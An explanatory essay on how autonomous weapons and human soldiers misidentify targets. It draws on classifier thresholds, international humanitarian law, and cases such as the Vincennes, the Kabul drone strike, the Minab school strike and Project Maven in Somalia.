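# Machine and Human Error in Military Targeting: Repeated, Alien and Enemy-Induced Mistakes

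## How a weapon recognises a target, and what counts as an error

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Some have existed for decades, such as naval guns that defend ships against missiles. In their automatic mode, a computer picks the threats and fires, and a sailor can stop it with an override switch. Newer weapons search for trucks, fuel tanks or people on the ground, often where civilians live. They rely on a classifier, a trained program that assigns sensor input to a category such as "tank", "ambulance" or "civilian". Both classifiers and soldiers make mistakes, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a machine's mistakes are morally worse than a soldier's when they are no more frequent.

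### From camera to trigger

Take a drone that searches a stretch of road for military trucks. Its camera delivers perhaps thirty images a second, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A detection program scans every image and draws boxes around whatever stands out as an object, which might be a vehicle, a shed or a cow. The classifier then works through the contents of each box and returns a score for every category on its list: say 0.83 for "military truck", 0.12 for "bus" and 0.05 for "ambulance". The category with the highest score is the classifier's answer, and that score is its confidence. (Many systems do both jobs in a single pass, but the logic is the same.)

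The program learned to recognise trucks from thousands of labelled images, not from a written description. An automatic procedure adjusted its internal numbers until its answers matched the labels. In the simplest designs, the classifier must choose from a fixed list of categories, so if the list doesn't include tractors, it will label a tractor as whichever listed category it most resembles. The classifier's confidence score is also easy to misread. A score of 0.83 means an 83 percent chance of being right only if answers with that score are right about 83 times in 100 on images like those the weapon will encounter in use.

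The drone then applies a rule that people wrote in advance. The rule might be to attack if the score for "military truck" is above a threshold of 0.9 in ten successive images, inside a certain area and before a certain hour. When an object meets these conditions, the drone steers towards it and the warhead explodes on impact. The classifier only supplies the label "military truck", but people decided before the launch that military trucks were targets.

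Armed forces differ in where they leave a person in this chain. A November 2026 Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, sets out the three usual arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system finds and tracks objects, but an operator must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes. According to the study, existing hardware and software already allow full autonomy. Ready-made civilian modules such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras, can detect and classify potential targets on board.

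### Moving the threshold

A false positive occurs when the classifier labels something as a target although nobody may attack it. A false negative occurs when the system misses a real target or mistakes it for something else. This can happen early, if the detection program never draws a box around a truck under a camouflage net, or late, if the truck gets a box but its score of 0.6 is below the threshold. A false positive can lead to an attack only if a harmless object gets a box, the wrong label and a score above the threshold.

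Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common. In a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles and 50 military trucks use the road. At a low threshold, the drones attack 45 trucks and 50 civilian vehicles (5 percent). At a high threshold, they attack 30 trucks and 5 civilian vehicles (0.5 percent). The higher threshold spares 45 civilian vehicles but lets 15 more trucks through.

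The same figures show why an "error rate" needs careful interpretation. At the low threshold, the classifier mistakes only one civilian vehicle in twenty for a truck, but more than half of all attacks (50 of 95) are on civilian vehicles because they far outnumber the trucks. A test on equal numbers of trucks and civilian vehicles would not reveal this.

The right threshold depends on how bad one judges each kind of error to be. Engineering can make both kinds rarer, but it can't settle that value judgement. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a real target, *W* the harm of wrongly attacking and *H* the harm of wrongly holding fire. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* from attacking and *p* × *H* from holding fire, so attacking does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *H*). Someone who thinks a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as letting a truck escape should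 therefore set the threshold at 0.9, and someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad should set it at 0.99.

An attacker with plenty of cheap drones may be tempted to use a low setting. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN remark that even if the algorithms err 25 percent of the time, the number of weapons makes up for it. That is plausible as a statement about the attacker's supply of drones, but it treats an error only as a wasted munition. A false positive may also mean that the weapon hits a family in a car.

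### What the law requires, and three ways for a civilian to die

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its central text on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which includes three duties relevant here.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be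 protected.

The classifier bears most directly on distinction. The rule about doubt works rather like a requirement for a high confidence threshold, although the protocol sets no number. Judging proportionality requires more than a label, because a score of 0.95 for "military truck" gives no information about the bus behind the truck or the military advantage of destroying the truck at that time. The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can contact after launch.

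Civilians can die in an attack for different reasons, which casualty counts often don't separate. If a drone's classifier labels an ambulance a military truck and the drone hits it, that is a misidentification. If the classifier correctly identifies a military truck but a gust of wind carries the drone into a house, the drone has missed. If the drone hits the truck and the blast kills a cyclist, the attack may still have been lawful, provided that the expected harm was proportionate and the attackers took the precautions they could. A better classifier would have saved the people in the ambulance, but not those in the house and probably not the cyclist.

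An attack can also be wrong when the recognition works. If the people who write the rule put school buses on the target list, a classifier that identifies school buses perfectly will produce only unlawful attacks. Each of these is a false positive when measured against the law, but the fault lies with whoever wrote the list, and making the classifier more accurate will not fix it.

### The claim that machine errors differ in kind

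James Dawes, a human rights scholar at Macalester College, made an early popular version of the argument against machine error in the September 2021 essay *An autonomous robot may have already killed people*. Common Dreams later ran an updated version as *Humanity's Final Arms Race*. Dawes grants that people misidentify targets too, but says the difference between human and algorithmic error is "like the difference between mailing a letter and tweeting". One targeting algorithm might run every weapon on a continent, so its mistake, unlike a single soldier's, would occur everywhere at once.

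Dawes also borrows the image of the runaway gun from Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons. A runaway gun is a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. A human crew can break the ammunition belt or point the barrel somewhere safe. Dawes says autonomous weapons lack that safeguard by definition, which is too strong. By definition they need no further human decision, but a weapon with a human on the loop can still have an off switch. Dawes's point does hold for a weapon that has no radio link.

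An algorithm can also work as designed and still repeat one bad answer across a whole population. Dawes cites software for Pittsburgh hospitals that treated asthma as lowering the risk from pneumonia, Google image recognition that labelled Black people as gorillas, and an Amazon recruiting tool that marked women down. The hospital software had found a real pattern in its records, where asthma patients did better, most likely because doctors treated them more aggressively. These cases date from the 2010s or earlier, so they illustrate the problem but are poor evidence of how often current models fail. Dawes adds that when such systems err "in bulk", their makers often cannot tell why, and so cannot tell what to fix or whom to hold responsible.

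The comparison between a letter and a tweet combines two ideas, a difference in scale and a difference in kind. A tweet reaches more people than a letter, and if the complaint is only that one bad algorithm will kill more civilians than one bad soldier, it is about scale and is uncontroversial. To show a difference in kind, the argument has to hold when the numbers are equal. Suppose two forces each attack 10,000 objects and each wrongly hit 100. One force consists of soldiers whose hundred errors have a hundred separate causes. The other uses a classifier whose hundred errors all come from one flaw. Nobody can explain the flaw, a change of season might make it cause many more errors, and an enemy could learn to trigger it. The question is whether the second force is morally worse.

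Someone who thinks that only the rate of wrongful harm matters will say no. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, comes close to this position. It calls an autonomous weapon technologically sophisticated if it complies with the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop, such as a piloted drone. It argues that states are obliged to deploy such a weapon because it spares soldiers psychological harm and the moral burden of killing. This argument depends on average performance, which is the same for the two forces above.

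The roboticist Ronald Arkin also compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave, and asks only that the machines do better. Part of the case is that machines lack the motives behind many atrocities. As Dawes (2022) summarises it in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, Arkin's weapons would not seek revenge or get angry or scared. That is a reason to expect fewer deliberate crimes, but it has little bearing on honest misidentification, which can happen without anger.

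In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) base their defence of these weapons on just war theory, which does not let a gain to one person simply cancel a wrong to another. They note that earlier defences were consequentialist, meaning that they judged the weapons by their overall results. For Simpson and Müller, the crucial question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, and they hold that some killer robots will meet this test. Their view allows for the claim that errors can differ in kind, because two weapons with the same total of wrongful deaths may spread the danger very differently.

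Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, sees the complaint that these weapons are not human as central to nearly every critique of them, and challenges such critiques. The argument based on machine error is less exposed to this challenge than most. A flaw that repeats, or that an enemy can trigger, would matter just as much if soldiers had it too. The objection that a machine's mistakes make no sense to people is more vulnerable, because it judges those mistakes by whether humans can understand them.

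### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, 19, a student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer (2026) described the strike in a *New York Times* report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, drawing on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. By their account, operators chose the gas station and programmed the drone to fly there, and its software chose only the exact target on arrival, most likely propane tanks.

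Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the investigators' reasons for thinking the drones were autonomous. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap fixed-wing type, and carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. The module from the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code showing which kinds of objects its developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

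This evidence varies in strength. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates also needs no antenna, and American Tomahawk missiles were already matching terrain against stored pictures in the 1980s. The code is the evidence that points to target recognition, but the public has only Ukrainian officials' word for what it contains. Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed a Jetson Orin, but the photographs were of two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone.

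Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The limits to civilians and Russian drones matter, because Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's confirmation that autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test about two years earlier.

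The published accounts suggest that the drone missed its target, not that its classifier mistook people for one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone did not get past an apartment block on its way in. It hit a wall, and the explosion caught people sheltering underneath. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) likewise reports that it failed to get around a building and never reached its target. The classifier's output in the last seconds is not public, so a wrong identification could have contributed to the crash, but nothing reported so far suggests one.

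The deaths are not clearly lawful harm to bystanders either, because that requires a lawful target. A fuel depot that supplies an army can be a lawful target, but local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects, such as pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. If they are right, the recognition software may have worked as its developers intended, and the wrong was in the choice of targets.

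Kramer also reports that some experts think weapons should one day be required to carry AI, because a weapon that can assess what is in front of it is safer than a shell that can't. This holds only if the weapon's target list is lawful. A drone trained to find propane tanks at gas stations, for example, becomes more dangerous to civilians as its recognition improves.

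## How people misidentify targets

Whether machine errors differ in kind from human ones depends on how people err. Those who claim a difference usually assume that soldiers' mistakes are independent, meaning that one soldier's error doesn't make the next soldier's more likely, and explicable, meaning that other people can work out afterwards why the soldier saw a threat. Some wartime errors fit both assumptions, but several of the best-documented ones don't.

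### The Vincennes and the Kabul drone strike

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai and was climbing out of Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain, Will Rogers, had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch of his missiles.

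The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the crew's testimony conflicted with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily at an ordinary airliner's speed and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had told Rogers that it was descending and speeding up as it approached.

The error seems to have begun when an operator reported a code of the type that Iranian F-14 fighters used. Fogarty's team thought he had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment trained on Bandar Abbas after the airliner moved away. Once the operators believed they were watching an F-14, the readings they passed on began to fit an attack. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment" and attributed it to stress, fixation on the task and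 an unconscious distortion of data. The equipment made mistakes easier, because the large displays in front of Rogers left out altitude. Someone had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to know whether the aircraft was climbing.

Several people in the control room made the same error, but not independently. They shared an internal voice circuit, and in later reports they repeated the F-14 identification more than they tested it. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it posed no threat. The error can be explained, but only with the help of the tapes. Several witnesses sincerely reported a descent that never happened, and without the tapes Fogarty would have had no recording to check their accounts against.

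The Vincennes crew was short of time, but crews with more time also misidentify targets. On August 29, 2021, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and the military had intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Corolla. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching him thought he was loading explosives, when he was most likely loading water containers. Their missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

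General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on September 17, after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, combined with confirmation bias (the habit of interpreting new information as support for existing beliefs) and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to argue against the team's conclusion.

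If people watching eight hours of video interpret every stop and every container in light of the same first guess, they grow more confident without learning much. Requiring a classifier to score "military truck" above 0.9 in ten successive images has a similar weakness, because whatever caused it to misclassify the first image is probably still there in the tenth.

### Shooting decisions in the laboratory

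Inquiries into single disasters can't show how common such biases are. Psychologists have tried to measure them with "shoot or don't shoot" tasks. *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll et al., 2002) describes the best-known task, in which a man appears on a screen in an everyday setting such as a park or a train station. He holds either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. Participants must press "shoot" or "don't shoot" almost at once, within 630 milliseconds in one version. Half of the men are Black and half are white, and each appears both armed and unarmed, so race doesn't predict who is armed.

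The scoring penalized failing to shoot an armed man more than shooting an unarmed one. Participants gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed one. They lost 40 for failing to shoot an armed man and 20 for shooting an unarmed one. To maximize their expected score, they should have shot whenever the probability of a gun exceeded one third. This threshold is low, but it doesn't depend on the man's race. Participants behaved as though it were lower for Black men. They shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, and failed to shoot armed white men more often than armed Black men.

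The average effect across such experiments is small. Mekawi and Bresin (2015) pooled 42 studies and expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results ordinarily vary. Participants were 0.13 standard deviations quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and 0.11 slower to decide against shooting unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. Their threshold for shooting was 0.19 lower for Black men, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.37.

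Other experiments come closer to the conditions of a battlefield. Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson (2008) found that participants were more likely to shoot at figures wearing Muslim headgear. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) tested 36 police officers against video opponents who either fired or surrendered. In one condition, a device could shoot small plastic bullets back at the officers. This threat made them anxious, and they shot more often at people who were surrendering. Their eye movements hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected and less on what they saw. Baumann and DeSteno (2010) found that making people angry led them to mistake harmless objects for guns more often. A machine's lack of anger may therefore prevent some honest mistakes as well as some crimes.

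Pressing a button in response to a photograph differs greatly from firing a weapon, and training seems to help. When Correll and colleagues (2007) compared Denver police officers with members of the public, both groups responded more slowly when the man and the object did not fit the stereotype, but only the public set a lower threshold for shooting Black men. For the comparison with machines, the direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Random errors would cancel out over a large group, but these don't, because people who have never met share the same stereotypes and react to fear in similar ways. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they occur together, on the same inputs or at the same time, more often than they would by chance.

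### The reasons people give

A soldier's explanation for shooting the wrong person may be unreliable, even though being able to give one seems to set human errors apart from a classifier's. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) casts doubt on such explanations. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. Only 12 percent chose the pair on the far left, while 40 percent chose the one on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

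Nisbett and Wilson also described experiments like these to outsiders and asked them to guess what would influence people. The outsiders' guesses resembled the reasons participants gave for their own behavior. Most likely, both groups drew on the same everyday theories about why people do things, and the participants had no special insight into their own minds. This usually goes unnoticed because the theories are often right.

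Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that people can report accurately on thoughts that held their attention at the time, especially if they speak while they are thinking. A pilot can reliably say "I was looking for a white Corolla", but can say much less reliably whether that search made a water container look like a bomb.

"Explicable" could therefore mean two things. It could mean that the person who erred can state the true cause, in which case human errors are often inexplicable. It could also mean that other people can recognise the error as one they might have made themselves. The Vincennes and Kabul mistakes are explicable in this second sense, and here human errors still differ from machine errors. But people can understand an error in this way because they share a human mind with the person who made it, which doesn't guarantee that anyone could have predicted the error or can prevent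 the next one.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from Just Security, describes how the building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard navy base on the same block. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. There was a sports field on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The change was visible in commercial satellite images, and the school had had an online presence for years.

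The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies American forces with target data, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the region, used that entry to set the coordinates. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News. The misidentification came from a label that was once correct but had gone out of date, not from anyone misreading an image that day.

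The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that at least one analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) sent the defense secretary a letter asking for an analysis of why the department ignored the analyst's concerns and kept revalidating the school as a military target.

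The commanders may also have had a more general warning. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was old and needed checking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said senior officers ignored the alerts for "expediency". According to the CNN text carried by KEYT, they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. This account is compatible with the story of the lost note. An alert about an entry's age would not have shown that the building was a school, but it would have given people a reason to look. American doctrine also offers an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started one.

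AI's part in the strike is disputed. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform which includes Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence shows that the school was one of them. Just Security reports that officials considered an AI error unlikely, but raises the possibility that such a tool passed on the old label with "a false aura of analytical confidence". According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article sharply hostile to the administration, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished Pentagon investigation blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI.

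These accounts are compatible, because officers can rely too much on an AI tool that has made no recognition error, for instance if it supplies targets faster than they can check them. A classifier might even have helped if someone had run it on recent images of the block. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag sites like this for human review.

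The number of dead is also uncertain. According to The New Arab and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while the Associated Press gives the state media figure as 168 people in all. Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* that at least 175 died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Just Security puts the toll at 165 or more. The lowest and most detailed total is the Minab prosecutor's final count, which Crust News gives as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The UN mission also found that at least 156 died, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The number of missiles is uncertain too. Just Security describes three impacts, the second on a prayer room where the principal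 had reportedly gathered the surviving pupils, while Crust News counts two missiles. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number of munitions as unknown.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by releasing its investigation report. Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to the CNN text in Egypt Independent. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that the head of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". By October, advisers to defense secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Pentagon has released it. The administration has not directly accepted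 responsibility, and it rejects the UN mission's finding that there are reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime. The account of the database error therefore rests on leaks, anonymous officials and satellite images, although these agree on the main point.

Minab does not fit the picture of scattered human error well. If four reviewers each worked alone from fresh images and missed the school one time in ten, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 cases. If all four instead relied on the same database entry, they would all be wrong whenever the entry was wrong, and adding a fifth reviewer who used the same entry would not help. Just Security compares Minab with the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly relied on an outdated map.

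A stale entry endangers one building, while a flaw in a classifier could endanger every building of a certain appearance. But the missing link between the analyst's tool and the database was not specific to Minab, and it could have kept corrections to any number of entries from being seen. The Decoder cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war. It is not publicly known how many of those had an outdated label.

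### Mistakes that form a pattern

The law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan argue in *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) that the word "mistake" often hides failures of this kind. Militaries tend to treat each wrongful strike as a separate misfortune, so they overlook the causes that strikes have in common. Hathaway and Khan describe how responsibility is spread across the people involved, so that each can blame the material someone else supplied. The specialist who estimates civilian casualties can feel that the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, and the commander can say that the figure was acceptable and the intelligence looked good.

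Khan had obtained the Pentagon's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian harm from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In her December 2021 investigation for the *New York Times*, she compared them with what she found on the ground. The military cited misidentification in 4 percent of the cases where it accepted that civilians had been killed or injured. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

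Khan did not visit a random sample of strikes, so we can't generalize her figures to the whole air war. But they suggest that official statistics understate the problem, since the military's assessors rarely visited a site or spoke to survivors. If misidentification accounts for about a third of the casualties, even a perfect classifier would prevent few of the other two thirds. Many of those people died because the attackers didn't notice civilians near a target they had identified correctly.

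### Project Maven in Somalia

If people misidentify targets so often, we might expect AI assistance to save lives. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published jointly by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, is one of the few attempts to check this against casualty records. It looks at Somalia, where American forces introduced Project Maven in December 2017. This Pentagon programme trained algorithms to detect people and vehicles in drone video. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts for the two years on either side of that date. The per-strike figures in the table are calculated from those counts.

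| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, but most of that increase came from the number of strikes, which multiplied by 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. Only this second figure bears on whether strikes became less discriminating, and any of several changes besides Maven could explain it. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes,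 and the military used private contractors more.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that this makes it nearly impossible to isolate the technology's effect. The analysis therefore doesn't show that Maven killed more civilians. There is better support for its narrower conclusion that no evidence exists of the reduction in harm that advocates promised. Bot Mutiny also cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which reports that early Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

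Shabibi also describes how, during the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, the Maven software detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

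If Barakat's account is right, it is hard to say whose error this was. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so a count of classifier errors would not include this case. Someone then had to judge that the vehicle was a threat, and the public record doesn't show how the commander reached that judgement or how much the alert influenced it.

### Heller and Bo on comparing errors

Much of this history fits Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapons against the complaint that they are not human. He argues that people are poor judges of targets because they trust too readily, cling to first impressions, and act under pressure and while afraid or angry. The Vincennes and Kabul inquiries could illustrate these failings. Heller expects autonomous weapons to misidentify targets less often because they don't share these limits. He also notes that a soldier who attacks a car in the genuine belief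 that it is a tank already escapes criminal punishment.

Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, disputes the comparison between human and machine error in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). Bo points out that nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors, so there is no human benchmark to compare a machine against. States have not agreed on how high an error rate would make a weapon unlawful. A weapon's accuracy in a test may also be a poor guide to its performance in a new conflict.

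Bo's more fundamental objection is that human and machine errors are now hard to tell apart. People choose the training data, label it and decide what counts as suspicious, so their assumptions end up in the classifier. The classifier's output then influences human decisions. Bo cites reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. One source said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If Lavender marks the wrong man and an officer approves the strike, the machine made the first mistake, the officer failed to catch it, and whoever set the pace of work made that failure likely. Bo borrows the term "forced error" for a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. It also fits cases where a crew trusts a wrong automatic identification, as with the Patriot missile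 batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Bo is right about how most armed forces use AI today, but the objection applies less well to a drone that attacks without a radio link, because the drone makes its final identification alone. Investigators who recover its software can run the same images through it and see whether the classifier gave the wrong label, even if they trace the cause back to a person who labelled the training data. Bo's argument also creates a problem for some critics of autonomous weapons, because it is harder to maintain that one kind of error is morally worse if nobody can cleanly separate the two.

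Armed forces could create the missing benchmark by comparing strike teams that use a given AI tool with teams that don't, under the same rules of engagement and against similar targets, and counting the civilians each team wrongly attacks. They could do this without dividing the blame for each death between a person and a program. They would need records of which strikes used AI, and the Pentagon has not released such records for Somalia.

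## Training data that does not match the battlefield

Even if an armed force knew exactly how often its classifier erred in tests, it couldn't assume the same rate in the next war. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes how developers commonly split one dataset at random, train the classifier on one part and test it on the other. Both parts then come from the same places, seasons and cameras, so the test reliably predicts performance only if the battlefield resembles the dataset. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the conditions of war often prevent such a resemblance. Enemies may also design inputs to cause errors, but a classifier can fail in a new theatre even if they don't.

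### Three ways a battlefield can differ

Let *x* be the sensor input and *y* the true category of the object. *P*(*x*, *y*) describes how often each combination of the two occurs. Distribution shift means that *P* differs between training and use. It has three basic forms.

With **changed inputs**, *P*(*x*), the probability of each appearance, differs between training and the battlefield, while *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each category given the appearance, stays the same. A classifier trained on tanks in summer grassland might be given images of tanks under snow, or images from a new infrared camera. The correct label is still "tank", but the training data contained few such examples.

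**The proportions of soldiers and civilians can change** while each group looks the same as it did in the training images, so *P*(*y*) differs but *P*(*x* | *y*) does not. This happens when a weapon trained on footage of a front line, where nearly everyone is a soldier, flies over a market town.

Things that look the same can have different roles in the training data and on the battlefield, so the probability of a label given an image, *P*(*y* | *x*), differs between them. A pickup truck with six men in the back may be carrying fighters in one war and farmers in another. A better camera doesn't help, because the two images could be identical. Roles can also change over time, as at Minab, where a former military building had become a school.

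Real deployments usually mix these. Moving a weapon from a desert to a city changes the background, the share of civilians and what a parked truck is likely to indicate.

### The same classifier among fewer combatants

The effect of a change in the proportions of combatants and civilians is easy to underestimate because the classifier itself gets no worse. Suppose it flags 99 percent of combatants (its sensitivity) and leaves 98 percent of civilians unflagged (its specificity). The table shows the results for 10,000 people as combatants become rarer.

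| Share of combatants | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,950 | 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 180 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 198 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 200 | 5% |

If *c* is the share of people who are combatants, the probability that a flagged person is a combatant is 0.99*c* / (0.99*c* + 0.02(1 − *c*)). This probability drops below one half when fewer than about one person in fifty is a combatant. A weapon whose flags were 98 percent correct in a balanced test might therefore be wrong in two out of three flags in the market town.

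A force that knows the new proportion of combatants can correct for it. A well-calibrated score of 0.9 from a classifier trained on equal numbers of combatants and civilians means odds of 9 to 1 that the person is a combatant. Where only one person in a hundred is a combatant, the odds for the same image are 9 to 99, or about 8 percent. A 90 percent probability would then require an original score of about 0.999. But the proportion is hard to find out, because it differs between a trench and the village behind it and changes whenever civilians flee or return.

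American Patriot missile batteries had this problem in Iraq in 2003, although they relied on programmed rules, not a trained classifier. The army had expected heavy missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter in the first 30 days, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. A system that mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile would raise 41 false alarms against nine real attacks. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after misidentifying them as missiles, killing three aircrew. The battery that hit the Tornado also lacked its communications equipment and received no identification signal from the aircraft. The army later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode.

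### How much accuracy classifiers lose

A model doesn't always become much less accurate when it is used in a new place. For *WILDS*, a collection of tests for distribution shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model on driving images from New York and tested it on images from California. Its accuracy fell only slightly, perhaps because American streets look much alike.

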